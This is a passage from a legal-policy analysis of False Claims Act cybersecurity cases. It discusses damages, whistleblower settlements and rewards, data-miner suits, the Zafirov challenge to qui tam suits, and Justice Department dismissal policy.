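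The case would have been much harder if the companies had run a poor test. The contract required tests "in accordance with industry standard practices," and experts can disagree about what those are. A company that ran one quick scan and called it sufficient might have had a decent defense, even if the scan was nearly useless. A testing requirement is easy to enforce only to the extent that it specifies what the test must involve.

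The plaintiff also has to connect the missing test to a request for money. Neither agreement identifies a document in which a company said it had completed the tests, so the government would probably have relied on implied certification. It would have argued that the state was misled because it was billed for the website without being told that nobody had tested it. The admitted facts clearly establish the violation, but not whether each invoice was misleading.

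Fraud is harder to prove when the case rests on a known defect. Glenn gave the government a disk that demonstrated the flaw, and his report to Cisco showed when the company knew about it. He could less easily show that Cisco had a duty to tell customers. To prove that silence about a defect was fraudulent, a plaintiff needs a promise that the defect contradicts, such as a contract term or a specific claim about security.

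Illumina allegedly claimed to follow standards, which is an affirmative statement of the kind Glenn's case seemed to lack. But such a claim is especially hard to prove false, because many standards describe how to manage risk without specifying exactly what to build. The FDA's quality rules for device makers, on which Lenore relied, work this way. When the agency revised them in 1996, it explained that they provide a framework and that manufacturers "fill in the details" for each device. A manufacturer can follow such a framework and still make a bad judgment and ship a device with a dangerous flaw, so the flaw does not prove that the manufacturer ignored the framework.

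The government's words for Illumina's program, such as "adequate," "sufficient" and "properly," raise the same difficulty because they are matters of degree. Illumina could have found experts to testify that its program was normal for the industry at the time. The settlement agreement does not identify which ISO or NIST standards Illumina claimed to follow, or exactly what it told customers. Contractors that post a score under NIST SP 800-171 have much less room to argue over such terms, because they have to account for each requirement.

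Knowledge is harder to prove too. Under *SuperValu*, it depends on what the company believed, and managers can sincerely believe they follow a loosely worded standard. The plaintiff's best approach is to find a specific requirement within the general claim. Lenore alleged that an internal test in 2020 had revealed passwords written into the software. If one of the standards Illumina cited clearly prohibited that, and the people making the claim had seen the test, the vague statement about standards would amount to a fairly straightforward false statement.

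Illumina paid more than Guidehouse, though the case against Illumina looks harder to prove. Illumina had been selling expensive machines to more than a dozen federal agencies and military departments for over seven years, while Guidehouse and Nan McKay had worked on one state program.

### Damages for a product that works

*United States v. Bornstein* (1976) concerned falsely labeled electronic tubes in Army radio equipment. The Supreme Court measured the government's loss as the market value the tubes would have had if they had met the specification, minus their actual market value.

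Suppose an agency pays $100,000 for a sequencer that reads DNA correctly but lets an intruder change the results. If an informed buyer would have paid $90,000, the loss is $10,000, which triples to $30,000. As in the Aerojet case, the supplier will argue that the loss is zero, while the government may ask for the full price, which triples to $300,000.

The $90,000 figure is hard to establish because nobody sells the same sequencer in secure and insecure versions. An expert could compare it with a rival's more secure machine, but the two will differ in other ways, and Lenore put Illumina's share of the market at about 80 percent. Another method is to use the cost of repairing the product, which favors Illumina because its patch was a download. But the machines had been vulnerable for years before the patch, and a laboratory worried about altered results would have had to spend time checking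 them.

Glenn argued that Cisco's system had no value because its main purpose was to improve security and it did the opposite. That argument is more persuasive for surveillance software than for a sequencer, whose main purpose isn't security, but it still seems exaggerated. Presumably the cameras recorded properly on most days, and customers used the recordings. Cisco described its payment as "in effect, a partial refund," which fits the view that the product was worth something but less than its price.

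Settlement agreements often state how much of the payment is restitution, which gives a rough idea of the loss the parties had in mind.

| Settlement | Total | Restitution | Total divided by restitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nan McKay | $3.7 million | $1.125 million | 3.3 |
| Cisco (states' part) | up to $6 million | one-third | 3.0 |
| Illumina | $9.8 million | $4.3 million | 2.3 |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | $2.3 million | 2.0 |

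Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under the False Claims Act in 2025* treats double damages as typical and suggests that Illumina's higher ratio may mean the Justice Department saw its failures as particularly egregious. That is possible, but the ratios are weak evidence of the department's view. Labeling a payment as restitution affects whether it is tax-deductible, so the parties have a reason to negotiate over the label. The agreement between Cisco and the states sets its one-third figure expressly for tax purposes, and Guidehouse's agreement gives no restitution figure.

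Unlike most missing security, a missing test can be priced, because a company can get a quote for one. Scanning a single web application would normally cost far less than $1.125 million, so Nan McKay's restitution probably covered more than the missing testing. It may also have covered part of the price of a website that the state would not have opened to the public if it had known that nobody had tested it.

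## ILC Dover, Honeywell Aerospace and Johnson Controls: what whistleblowers contribute and earn

Insiders have started most of the cases so far, and former employees started the three that ILC Dover, Honeywell Aerospace and Johnson Controls settled in the fall of 2026. The companies agreed to pay about $20 million in total, of which about $3.6 million goes to whistleblowers. Whether that is a good reward depends on what the whistleblowers gave up and whether anyone outside the companies could have found the same problems.

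### The three settlements

ILC Dover, best known for making NASA's spacesuits, and a related company, ILC Astrospace, settled in November for $13 million. The government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 they knowingly billed the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA while breaking the cybersecurity terms of their contracts. Starks reported that they allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards and did not write and update a security plan for each system that needed one. The relator was Philip Root, ILC's former director of cybersecurity.

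Ingersoll Rand, a manufacturer that bought ILC Dover in June 2024, said it learned of the matter after the purchase and that ILC Dover complied by October 2024. Ingersoll Rand settled without admitting liability. If its account is right, the new owner took about four months to fix problems that had allegedly lasted six years. This suggests the requirements could be met, though Ingersoll Rand presumably had more money to spend on them.

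Honeywell Aerospace agreed in August to pay $2,042,518 to settle alleged violations under a single Defense Department contract from April 2020 through December 2023. Its settlement agreement with the Justice Department lists two networks, Grey and Gold, that allegedly fell short of NIST SP 800-171, but the department's press release mentioned only one.

Rachel Tenney, a former senior IT project management specialist at Honeywell, filed that suit on March 25, 2022. Her complaint concerned quantum computing work for the government, according to the Independent Tribune, a North Carolina newspaper. She alleged that scientists shared data about advanced technologies on a network without basic safeguards and that Honeywell failed to report cyber incidents. Tenney said the network was "a sitting duck" for the 2020 attack in which hackers linked to the Russian government spread malware through SolarWinds'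 network-monitoring software.

The government intervened over the cybersecurity violations in Tenney's case on August 18, 2026, the day it signed the settlement, but declined to join her other allegations (Nixon Peabody, *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gaps*, 2026). The settlement does not cover any failure to report incidents. The government could still sue over matters outside the settlement, but Tenney gave up her right to do so.

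Honeywell Aerospace admitted no wrongdoing and said it complies with all its cybersecurity obligations. It became a separate company in June 2026 and said it wanted to resolve the dispute, which predated the separation, without more litigation.

The third settlement, for $5 million, involved Johnson Controls and two subsidiaries, which supply heating, ventilation and other building systems. AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement, lists contracts and subcontracts involving NASA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Justice. From January 2018 to August 2025, Johnson Controls allegedly failed to control access to protected information because it did not know enough about its own computer systems. Its security plan and plans for fixing weaknesses were also allegedly inadequate.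 The settlement includes no finding of liability.

Kelly Vance and David Thomas sued Johnson Controls separately. Vance, a former employee, receives $850,000, and AiSeek mentions no payment to Thomas. The rule against a second suit on the same facts might explain that, or the two may have made a private arrangement.

### What an insider can see

The allegation that Johnson Controls did not know its own systems shows why outsiders miss so much. An auditor usually checks the systems on the company's own list. If the list leaves out a server, the auditor has no particular reason to look for it, but an engineer who stores drawings on that server every day knows it exists. Similarly, only someone who knows how many systems ILC runs can tell that it is missing security plans.

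Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, argues that cybersecurity violations are hard to detect without "an inside window" into the company. The firm has a financial interest in this claim, but it is probably right. LOGZONE is the main counterexample, though government assessments like the one it received are rare.

Insiders can also help to prove knowledge. Tenney says she repeatedly warned her managers after the SolarWinds attack. If she did, they would struggle to argue that they honestly believed the network was secure. An outside penetration tester can prove that a vulnerability exists, but not that anyone at the company knew about it.

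An insider's knowledge also has limits. Tenney left Honeywell in August 2021, but the alleged violations continued for another 28 months. She could not have seen the later conduct herself, so the government presumably learned about it from its own investigation or from Honeywell.

Many of these relators had been responsible for the security they later complained about. Root directed cybersecurity at ILC, Kevin Berich was MORSECORP's head of security, and Brian Markus ran compliance at Aerojet. Those jobs gave them excellent evidence, but a company can argue that fixing the problem was their responsibility. That argument is weaker if managers refused the relator's requests for money or authority, but it could be quite strong if the relator had both and did nothing until a lawyer became involved.

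### How long it takes

In several cases, the dates are precise enough to calculate how long the alleged violations lasted before anyone sued and how long the suit then took. The suit against Raytheon, a defense contractor, was filed on August 31, 2021, according to its 2025 settlement agreement with the Justice Department.

| Defendant | First alleged violation | Suit filed | Settlement | Years before suit | Years from suit to settlement |
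|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State | January 2018 | October 2022 | October 2024 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| MORSECORP | January 2018 | January 2023 | March 2025 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Raytheon | 2015 | August 2021 | May 2025 | about 6 | 3.7 |
| Honeywell | April 2020 | March 2022 | August 2026 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

News reports about ILC and Johnson Controls do not give the dates of the relators' suits, but Johnson Controls settled almost nine years after its first alleged violation, and ILC settled about eight or nine years after its first.

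The figures for the years before a suit can be misleading. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to meet NIST SP 800-171, so when a violation is dated from January 2018, the underlying security gap may be much older. An employee who joined the company in 2021 could hardly have sued in 2018. Still, these companies allegedly sent invoices for years without anyone telling the government what was wrong.

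Filing a suit does not stop the violation. Honeywell's alleged noncompliance continued for 21 months after Tenney sued, and Penn State's for about 13 months after Matthew Decker did. Tenney's case stayed under seal until a court *Order* (2026) released a redacted complaint in late August 2026. A seal protects the investigation, but it also prevents a relator from warning the public that missile drawings or quantum research are at risk. The relator has no financial reason to hurry, since each additional invoice can add to the recovery.

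### What relators earn

Relators receive similar percentages of settlements, so the dollar value of their shares varies widely with the size of the settlement. The Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* announces a settlement with a larger company, while its *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* announces one with Swiss Automation, a small supplier of metal parts.

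| Defendant | Relator's former job | Settlement | Relator's share | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILC | Director of cybersecurity | $13,000,000 | $2,350,000 | 18.1 |
| Raytheon | Director of engineering | $8,400,000 | $1,512,000 | 18.0 |
| Johnson Controls | Employee | $5,000,000 | $850,000 | 17.0 |
| Honeywell | Senior IT project management specialist | $2,042,518 | $375,823 | 18.4 |
| Swiss Automation | Quality-control manager | $421,234 | $65,291 | 15.5 |

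All five shares are in the lower half of the 15 to 25 percent range for cases that the government joins. Within that range, how much a whistleblower receives depends almost entirely on the size of the settlement. Root received about 36 times as much as Swiss Automation's quality-control manager, though he seems unlikely to have taken 36 times the risk.

Tenney's case gives some idea of what whistleblowers risk. She alleged that Honeywell reprimanded her, subjected her to "hostile and threatening treatment" and escorted her out of its Minnesota office. About five years passed between her departure and the settlement, so her share comes to roughly $75,000 a year before tax. That would be poor compensation for someone who could not find work in the field again, though a bonus for someone who quickly found an equally good job.

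Honeywell must also pay $350,000 for Tenney's legal costs, nearly as much as her own share. Few employees could afford a lawyer for a four-year investigation without the rule that defendants pay these costs. But relators' lawyers often also take a percentage of the share, commonly a third or more. If Tenney agreed to give her lawyers a third, she would keep about $250,500.

Tenney also gave up any retaliation claim under the False Claims Act and Minnesota law, and Honeywell's agreement lists no separate payment for lost wages. The claim may have been weak, or she may have preferred a guaranteed payment to several more years of litigation. Honeywell dropped any claims against her connected with the suit or her employment, which protects her from a countersuit over, for example, any documents she took with her.

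An employee deciding whether to sue doesn't know any of these outcomes in advance. Suppose someone earns $140,000 a year and thinks a suit has a 30 percent chance of producing a $2 million settlement. An 18 percent share is $360,000, of which $240,000 remains after the lawyer takes a third. The expected payment is 0.3 × $240,000 = $72,000 before tax, and it would arrive several years later. If suing has more than about a 50 percent chance of costing the employee a year's salary, the employee loses money on average. With a $13 million settlement and the same odds, the expected payment is $468,000.

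So whistleblowers stand to earn the least at small suppliers, which are also less likely to employ anyone who understands NIST SP 800-171. Lawyers who work for a share of the recovery will be choosy about small cases because they too would earn less.

### Why people sue anyway

In the best-known study of relators' experiences, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2010, Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello interviewed 26 people who had brought successful suits against drug companies. All of them denied that money had motivated them. They cited integrity, public safety and fear of being blamed for the fraud. Of the 22 insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the problem within the company, and only six of the 26 relators had set out to file a qui tam suit. The median award was $3 million, yet most thought their net recovery was small for the time it took and the damage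 to their careers.

People who have just received millions of dollars have a reason to say that money was not their motive. The study also left out everyone whose suit failed, who probably had worse experiences. But the finding that most insiders complained internally first is easier to believe, partly because Markus, Decker and Tenney all describe doing so.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found stronger evidence that money motivates whistleblowers. Their *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) examined how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain all of this large gap.

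The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. An employee may complain out of conscience, see a lawyer about losing their job, and learn that the lawyer will take the case because of the possible reward. The reward would then increase the number of suits even if no relator set out to get it.

Dyck and colleagues also found that in 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that they were fired, quit under pressure or lost significant responsibilities. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and someone who has already lost a job has less to lose by going public. Even so, anyone thinking of suing their employer should probably expect to leave.

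### Reporting internally or suing first

An internal report is the natural first step for someone who mainly wants the network fixed, because it can work in days, while a lawsuit takes years. At Georgia Tech, an internal complaint that led to a billing freeze got antivirus software installed almost immediately.

Reporting a problem to the company before suing is financially risky for a whistleblower. The company may reduce its damages by promptly disclosing the problem to the government, which would shrink the whistleblower's share of any later recovery. A colleague may also file suit first. The company also learns who is complaining, whereas a sealed suit would usually have kept the whistleblower's name from it for some time.

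To win a retaliation claim, an employee has to show that the employer knew the employee was trying to stop a violation. Some courts have made this harder for compliance staff, reasoning that a manager who hears a compliance officer report a problem may think the officer is just doing the job. A security director can reduce this risk by saying in an email that the company may be making false claims to the government, not just that its software is out of date. Such an email is also much more useful to the Justice Department later.

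Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny* rightly argues that a company's internal auditors are well placed to find unsupported security claims before an outsider does. But employees had often found the problem already. Markus and Tenney both say they told their employers what was wrong well before they sued.

### The surge in suits from outsiders

Relators filed a record 980 suits in fiscal year 2024 and 1,297 in fiscal year 2025, an increase of 32 percent. Much of the growth comes from data miners, relators who have never worked for the company they sue but search public records for signs of fraud, increasingly with AI (Bantz, 2026, *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*). The Justice Department attributes nearly half of all qui tam suits since 2024 to data miners.

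If that proportion held across both years, everyone else filed somewhat more than 1,140 suits, or fewer than 650 a year. Relators of all kinds had filed 713 in fiscal year 2023. Suits from insiders may therefore not have risen at all, so the record totals are poor evidence that more employees are coming forward.

AI has also made complaints longer. Scott Marrah, a defense lawyer, told Bantz that allegations that would once have filled a paragraph now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations. The added detail isn't necessarily accurate, so somebody still has to check each claim. Marrah described a client that the government subpoenaed because its own analysis had flagged the client as an outlier. The client had a good explanation, the government listened, and the investigation appears to have ended. Defense lawyers worry that well-funded data miners will be less willing than the government to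 drop a bad case.

The Justice Department wants to encourage strong suits by data miners and discourage weak ones. In April 2026 it started an initiative called FOCUS, short for "fraud oversight through careful use of statistics," which invites data miners to show officials how their methods work. The Act generally bars suits that repeat allegations already disclosed in federal reports, certain federal proceedings or the news media, unless the relator is an original source of the information. In *Schindler Elevator Corp. v. United States ex rel. Kirk* (2011), the Supreme Court held that even an agency's written answer to a public records request counts as a federal report. But a court cannot dismiss a suit on this ground if the government objects, so a data miner whom the department trusts has a much better chance of avoiding dismissal.

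The surge in suits may delay insiders' cybersecurity cases. Gejaa Gobena, a former federal fraud prosecutor, told Bantz that the government is "getting overwhelmed." The Justice Department must investigate a data miner's suit as well as one like Tenney's, which took more than four years.

### Can data mining find a false security score?

Data mining works well on health care billing because there are millions of claims to compare. A clinic that bills for 30 hours of therapy in one day stands out, and the bill itself is the false statement. A contractor's assessment score is a single number in a database the public cannot search. A data miner can use public spending records to find companies whose contracts probably contain the security clause, but those records do not show the score a company posted or what is on its network.

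Some violations leave public traces. Anyone can look up which service handles a company's email, and MORSECORP's email host was one of the problems in its settlement. A data miner could search for defense contractors that use ordinary commercial email and compare the providers with the federal list of authorized cloud services. Internet scans can reveal outdated software on public-facing machines, and job advertisements occasionally show that a company is hiring someone to write its first security plan.

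Such a search would identify suspects but would not establish a case against them. The company might keep all its protected information on a separate system, in which case its ordinary email would break no rule. The data miner would also have to allege, in detail, that the company knew it was out of compliance when it asked for payment. Breaking into the network to check would be a crime. Justin Lugar, another former fraud prosecutor, told Bantz that the analysis has to be a "substitute" for an insider, and that public data about cybersecurity is nowhere near good enough for that.

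The best data to search is in the department's own database. Officials could look for companies that posted a high score on the day they finished their security plan, as MORSECORP did, or for two-person machine shops that claim a perfect 110. They could also compare each company's self-assessed score with what government assessors found at similar companies. The search would also flag honest companies, so an official would have to visit before accusing anyone, but it would at least help the department decide where to send its few assessors.

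## Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates: whether private whistleblowers may sue for the government

Whistleblowers such as Markus and Tenney could sue only because the False Claims Act lets private people bring a case in the government's name. At least three Supreme Court justices have questioned whether the Constitution allows that. The Justice Department can also end almost any of these suits, and in September 2026 it told its lawyers to consider doing so more often.

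### How the challenge began

In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a doctor accused a consulting company of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. The Justice Department declined to intervene, let him litigate for years and then asked the court to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court held that the department may seek dismissal if it first intervenes, which it can do late in a case if it shows good cause.

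Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, reading the Act as giving the department no power to dismiss a suit it had declined to take over. He also wrote that there were "substantial arguments" that private relators may not represent the United States in court, because Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the president. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett voted with the majority but agreed with Thomas that the constitutional arguments were substantial. The Court did not rule on those arguments, but defendants began raising them regularly. Most trial judges rejected them, according to *True Facts About False Claims* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

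Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, of the federal district court in Tampa, accepted this argument in 2024. Dr. Clarissa Zafirov had sued her employer, Florida Medical Associates, and related companies in 2019, alleging that they gave Medicare false diagnosis codes to get higher payments. The government declined to intervene, and Zafirov pursued the case alone for several years before the defendants challenged her right to bring it.

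Mizelle relied on the Appointments Clause, which controls how "officers of the United States" get their jobs. The president appoints the senior ones with the Senate's consent, and Congress can let the president acting alone, a court or a department head appoint lesser ones. Relators file complaints without anyone appointing them, so if they are officers, they have no authority to sue.

Under *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), a person is an officer if they exercise significant authority under federal law and occupy a continuing position established by law. Mizelle found that relators exercise significant authority because they enforce federal law in court, as election commissioners and special prosecutors do. She also found that they occupy a continuing position, an "office of relator" that exists whether or not anyone currently fills it. She dismissed the case because Zafirov was the only person pursuing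 it.

### The Eleventh Circuit's reversal

The federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama reversed that decision on September 1, 2026. Judge Elizabeth Branch held that relators are not officers because they have no continuing position (opinion reproduced in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, 2026).

Branch looked at how long a relator's role lasts, how the relator is paid and whether anyone else can take over the duties. The role lasts for one case, and the relator receives a single award only if the case is won. No one replaces a relator who gives up, although the estate of a relator who dies or goes bankrupt can continue the case.

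The closest precedents are from the nineteenth century. In 1879 the Supreme Court held that a surgeon who examined pension applicants for a fee was not an officer, because he worked only when an applicant came to him. In 1890 it reached the same conclusion about a merchant whom customs officials called in to value particular imports. The defendants relied instead on *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), which treated an independent counsel as an officer even though she had only one investigation to finish. But as Branch pointed out, she was on the public payroll and had taken over the investigation from someone else.

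This reading of the precedents seems right, but its result is slightly strange. A stranger with a financial stake can prosecute fraud for the government without a proper appointment because the job is temporary, though a permanent employee doing similar work may need one. The court avoided the strangest part of this result by not deciding whether relators exercise significant authority, and it only assumed that the *Lucia* test applies to people who do not work for the government.

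The court sent the defendants' two other arguments back to the district court. The defendants say the president cannot ensure that the laws are faithfully executed, as the Take Care Clause requires, without enough control over relators. They also say that suing on behalf of the United States is part of the executive power that the Vesting Clause places in the president. The district court ruled against relators in 2024, so another ruling against them is quite possible.

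### The case for each side

The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a business-friendly legal group, says that the Act hands "private bounty hunters the Executive's sword." The argument behind this phrase is serious. A government lawyer deciding whether to sue a missile maker can consider whether the violation was minor, whether the company fixed it and whether the suit would disrupt an important program. The lawyer answers to superiors, who answer to the president. A relator has no duty to consider any of this and may earn millions by suing, and the president cannot fire the relator.

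Supporters of relators reply that the government keeps the powers that matter, because it can take over the case, settle it or have it dismissed. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* stresses that the Act gives the government significant control whether or not it intervenes. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Stevens* (2000), which protected states from whistleblower suits, also supports the relators' side. The Court reasoned that the Act assigns the relator part of the government's claim for damages, somewhat as a business might sell a debt to a collector. On that view, a relator is partly pursuing a private interest. But the Court expressly left the Article II question open.

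History is probably the relators' best argument. The First Congress, which included several of the Constitution's drafters, passed laws that let private informers sue and keep part of the penalty. One 1790 law let an informer sue a census official for failing to file returns and keep half the fine. The founders would presumably have objected if they had thought such suits violated the Constitution they had just adopted. According to Law360's *Jessica Penelow, et al v. Janssen Products LP*, the whistleblowers in another pending case point to the False Claims Act's unbroken history since 1863.

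The challengers answer that an old practice can still be unconstitutional, because Congress can make mistakes. They also note that many early laws offered informers a share of a fixed fine, which gave them less power than a suit for billions of dollars in triple damages does. Mizelle did not find the history persuasive either. Still, anyone who argues that the Constitution forbids a practice should explain why the people who wrote the Constitution adopted that practice almost immediately. The difference in scale doesn't seem enough to explain it.

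The executive branch is defending relators' right to sue. The government declined to join Zafirov's fraud claims but entered the case to argue that her right to sue was constitutional. Its position somewhat weakens the argument that whistleblowers are taking the president's power, since the president's own lawyers disagree. The challengers can reply that the separation of powers also protects the public, so the president cannot waive it.

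### Other courts and the Supreme Court

Every federal appeals court that has ruled on these suits has upheld them, but some judges want to reconsider whether they are constitutional. In the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote in 2025 of "constitutional flaws" in the system. Judge James Ho urged the court that November to revisit the issue, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*. The full Fifth Circuit upheld the suits in 2001, so an ordinary three-judge panel cannot strike them down, but the full court could overrule that decision.

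The largest pending case is *United States ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products*, in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Two whistleblowers accused Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, of causing false claims by promoting HIV drugs for unapproved uses. They won $1.64 billion without the government's help. Law360 reported that the judges showed "little eagerness to gut" the whistleblower system at the March 2026 argument. The judges also had doubts about the evidence and the jury instructions. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* expected the court to decide the case on grounds other than whether whistleblowers may sue. The court has since appointed a mediator, and it may not rule if the parties settle.

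The Supreme Court has already declined one chance to decide the constitutional question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly Co* shows that on May 18, 2026, the Court rejected a petition from the drug maker Eli Lilly that listed this question first. Four justices must agree to hear a case, so Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett would need one more vote. The rejection is only weak evidence of how the Court would rule, because justices turn down cases for many reasons and the *Zafirov* appeal was still pending.

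Lawyers disagree about whether *Zafirov* will reach the Supreme Court. Barnes & Thornburg, in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge*, considers review less likely because the appeals courts agree and part of the case is unfinished. Lawyers at Sheppard expected a petition, according to Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges*. The usual 90-day deadline fell on November 30, 2026, though a request for rehearing or more time would have moved it. There are no public reports of a petition, and the defendants may well prefer to try their remaining arguments in the district court first.

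### The Justice Department's power to dismiss

After *Polansky*, a relator has very little protection if the department wants to end the case. The relator gets a hearing, but the judge must give the government's reasons substantial deference and grant dismissal in "all but the most exceptional cases."

The Fifth Circuit applied this rule on November 13, 2026, in a suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. Brook Jackson had worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, which ran three of the trial sites. She alleged that Pfizer had submitted manipulated data to the Food and Drug Administration. The department declined to intervene and let the case continue, but later asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden agencies with demands for evidence. Willett (2026), writing for the court, upheld the dismissal and described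 the claims as the government's to control.

Dismissals over relators' objections have become more common. In an April letter to the department, Senator Chuck Grassley (2026), who wrote the 1986 amendments that strengthened private suits, cited reports of 25 such dismissals in 2025, up from about six a year under the previous administration. But 25 is less than 2 percent of the record 1,297 suits relators filed in fiscal year 2025. The count may understate the department's influence, because some relators presumably give up once they learn it will seek dismissal.

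Grassley worries most about dismissals unrelated to the strength of the case. An agency might oppose a suit out of embarrassment at having missed the fraud. Employees may also be less willing to risk their careers if the department can end a strong case after years of work. The department told Grassley in 2025 that since January 2020 it had sought dismissal in ten cases that it had initially declined. Late dismissals were therefore rare until then, but the reported total for 2025 does not show how many came late.

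On September 18, 2026, the department revised the Justice Manual, its internal rulebook. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Rewrites the Rules on Whistleblower Suits* (2026), a critical blog post, says the department's lawyers must now consider dismissal whenever they decline a case and keep reconsidering it as the case goes on. Paul Perkins, who helped oversee the change before leaving for a firm that defends companies, told Bloomberg News that the department would use its power "more aggressively" and that the revision gives defendants an opening to ask the department for dismissal (reprinted in Claims Journal as *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed*, 2026).

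Under the same revision, informal agency guidance cannot create legal duties. This will be little help to most defense contractors, because their contracts make NIST SP 800-171 binding. The rule could matter in disputes like Georgia Tech's, where the parties disagreed partly over which computers a score had to cover. If the government's answer came only from guidance, its lawyers might hesitate to rely on it.

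These policies may make it easier to defend the constitutionality of private suits. The Take Care argument depends on the president having too little control over relators, and each dismissal by the department is evidence of that control.

### The fraud task force

The administration also wants more private suits about federal benefit programs. On March 16, 2026, President Trump created the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud, which focuses on those programs. In the same order, he told the Justice Department to promote strong whistleblower suits about them and to review those suits quickly.

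According to a Justice Department memo of May 27, relators can take some benefits cases forward on their own, but under the department's "ultimate control," and the department may still dismiss a case if the evidence turns out to be poor. The law firm Reed Smith lists factors that favor letting a relator proceed: supporting evidence, allegations that are not "novel or complex," and potential damages under $10 million.

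The memo does not cover a defense contractor's false security score. Even if the department applied the same factors to cybersecurity, many cases would fit them badly. The damages are often small enough to fit, but the technical rules are complicated and courts have decided few of the legal questions. Benefits cases could also take lawyers away from cybersecurity. Reed Smith puts departures from the Justice Department since January 2025 at about 7,500. Those losses could lead the department either to leave more suits to relators or to dismiss more of them.

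### Cybersecurity enforcement without private suits

Chou, McElroy and McGuinness (2026) report that private suits produced more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments in fiscal year 2025, or about 78 percent. That total seems to include the disputed Janssen judgment. Without it, the private share would be about 71 percent.

Cybersecurity enforcement appears to depend on relators even more. They began the suits against Aerojet, Cisco, Penn State, Georgia Tech, MORSECORP, Illumina, Raytheon, Swiss Automation, ILC, Honeywell and Johnson Controls, which settled for about $63 million in total. LOGZONE, which the government caught through its own assessment, paid about $507,000. This list is incomplete, but the gap is so large that a few missing cases would not change it much.

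If the Supreme Court ended private suits entirely, the Justice Department could still sue under the Act. It could take over promising cases, though time limits might bar some old claims. Employees could still report violations to the government, and the ban on retaliation would probably survive because that claim belongs to the employee. But employees would lose the right to a share of the money, and an official could ignore a tip more easily than a lawsuit. Companies would also have less reason to disclose violations early, since no employee could sue first.

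Congress could replace some of the incentive by paying for tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases, but the agency decides whether to sue. A similar program for contractors would avoid most of the Article II problem. It would work well for someone like Root or Tenney, whose allegations the government eventually took up, but not for Markus, who took his case to trial after the government declined to join it.

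A narrower ruling might bar relators only from pursuing cases that the government declines to join. Most of the cybersecurity cases that settled could probably have gone ahead under such a ruling, because the government joined them before they settled. The main loss would be cases like Aerojet's, which produced the most detailed court rulings on whether false cybersecurity statements matter to the government.

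Frequent dismissals would have a similar effect. Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department's senior False Claims Act official, has reportedly said that the department will dismiss suits that the allegedly defrauded agency does not support. The Defense Department has reasons not to support a cybersecurity suit. It may need the contractor's products, and it has complained about the cost of its own security program. A contractor that disputes materiality will also want to question contracting officers under oath about what they knew, and the government cited the burden of producing such evidence as one reason for ending Jackson's case.

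For now, the department still treats cybersecurity as a priority and is unlikely to dismiss a suit with good documents and a cooperative agency. An employee who has weaker evidence, or who accuses a supplier that the military cannot easily replace, faces a greater risk of dismissal. If that risk cut the chance of a $2 million settlement from 30 percent to 20 percent, the employee's expected payment after the lawyer's share would fall from about $72,000 to $48,000, while the risk to their career would stay the same.

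## How far the settlements deter false attestations

A contractor tempted to overstate its security will weigh the money it saves by lying against how much it might have to pay and how likely that is. The possible amount is fairly easy to gauge because the Justice Department publishes its settlements. Since launching the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021, the department has announced at least 20 cybersecurity settlements under the False Claims Act, worth about $102.3 million in total. The chance of having to pay is harder to estimate but seems very low.

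### Twenty settlements

Almost everything in the third column below is an allegation, although Guidehouse, Nan McKay and MORSECORP admitted some facts.

| Date | Defendant and amount | Alleged falsehood or violation | Begun by a relator? | Breach or exposure of data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar. 2022 | Comprehensive Health Services, $930,000 | Left some patients' records outside the secure system it had billed for | Yes | None reported |
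| July 2022 | Aerojet Rocketdyne, $9,000,000 | Overstated its compliance to the Defense Department and NASA | Yes | Yes, allegedly undisclosed |
| Mar. 2023 | Jelly Bean Communications Design, $293,771 | Ran an insecure website for children's health insurance | No | Yes |
| Sept. 2023 | Verizon, $4,091,317 | Sold agencies an internet service without some required controls | No, self-disclosed | None reported |
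| May 2024 | Insight Global, $2,700,000 | Failed to protect COVID-19 contact-tracing data | Yes | Allegedly |
| June 2024 | Guidehouse and Nan McKay, $11,300,000 | Opened a rental-aid website without required tests | Yes | Yes |
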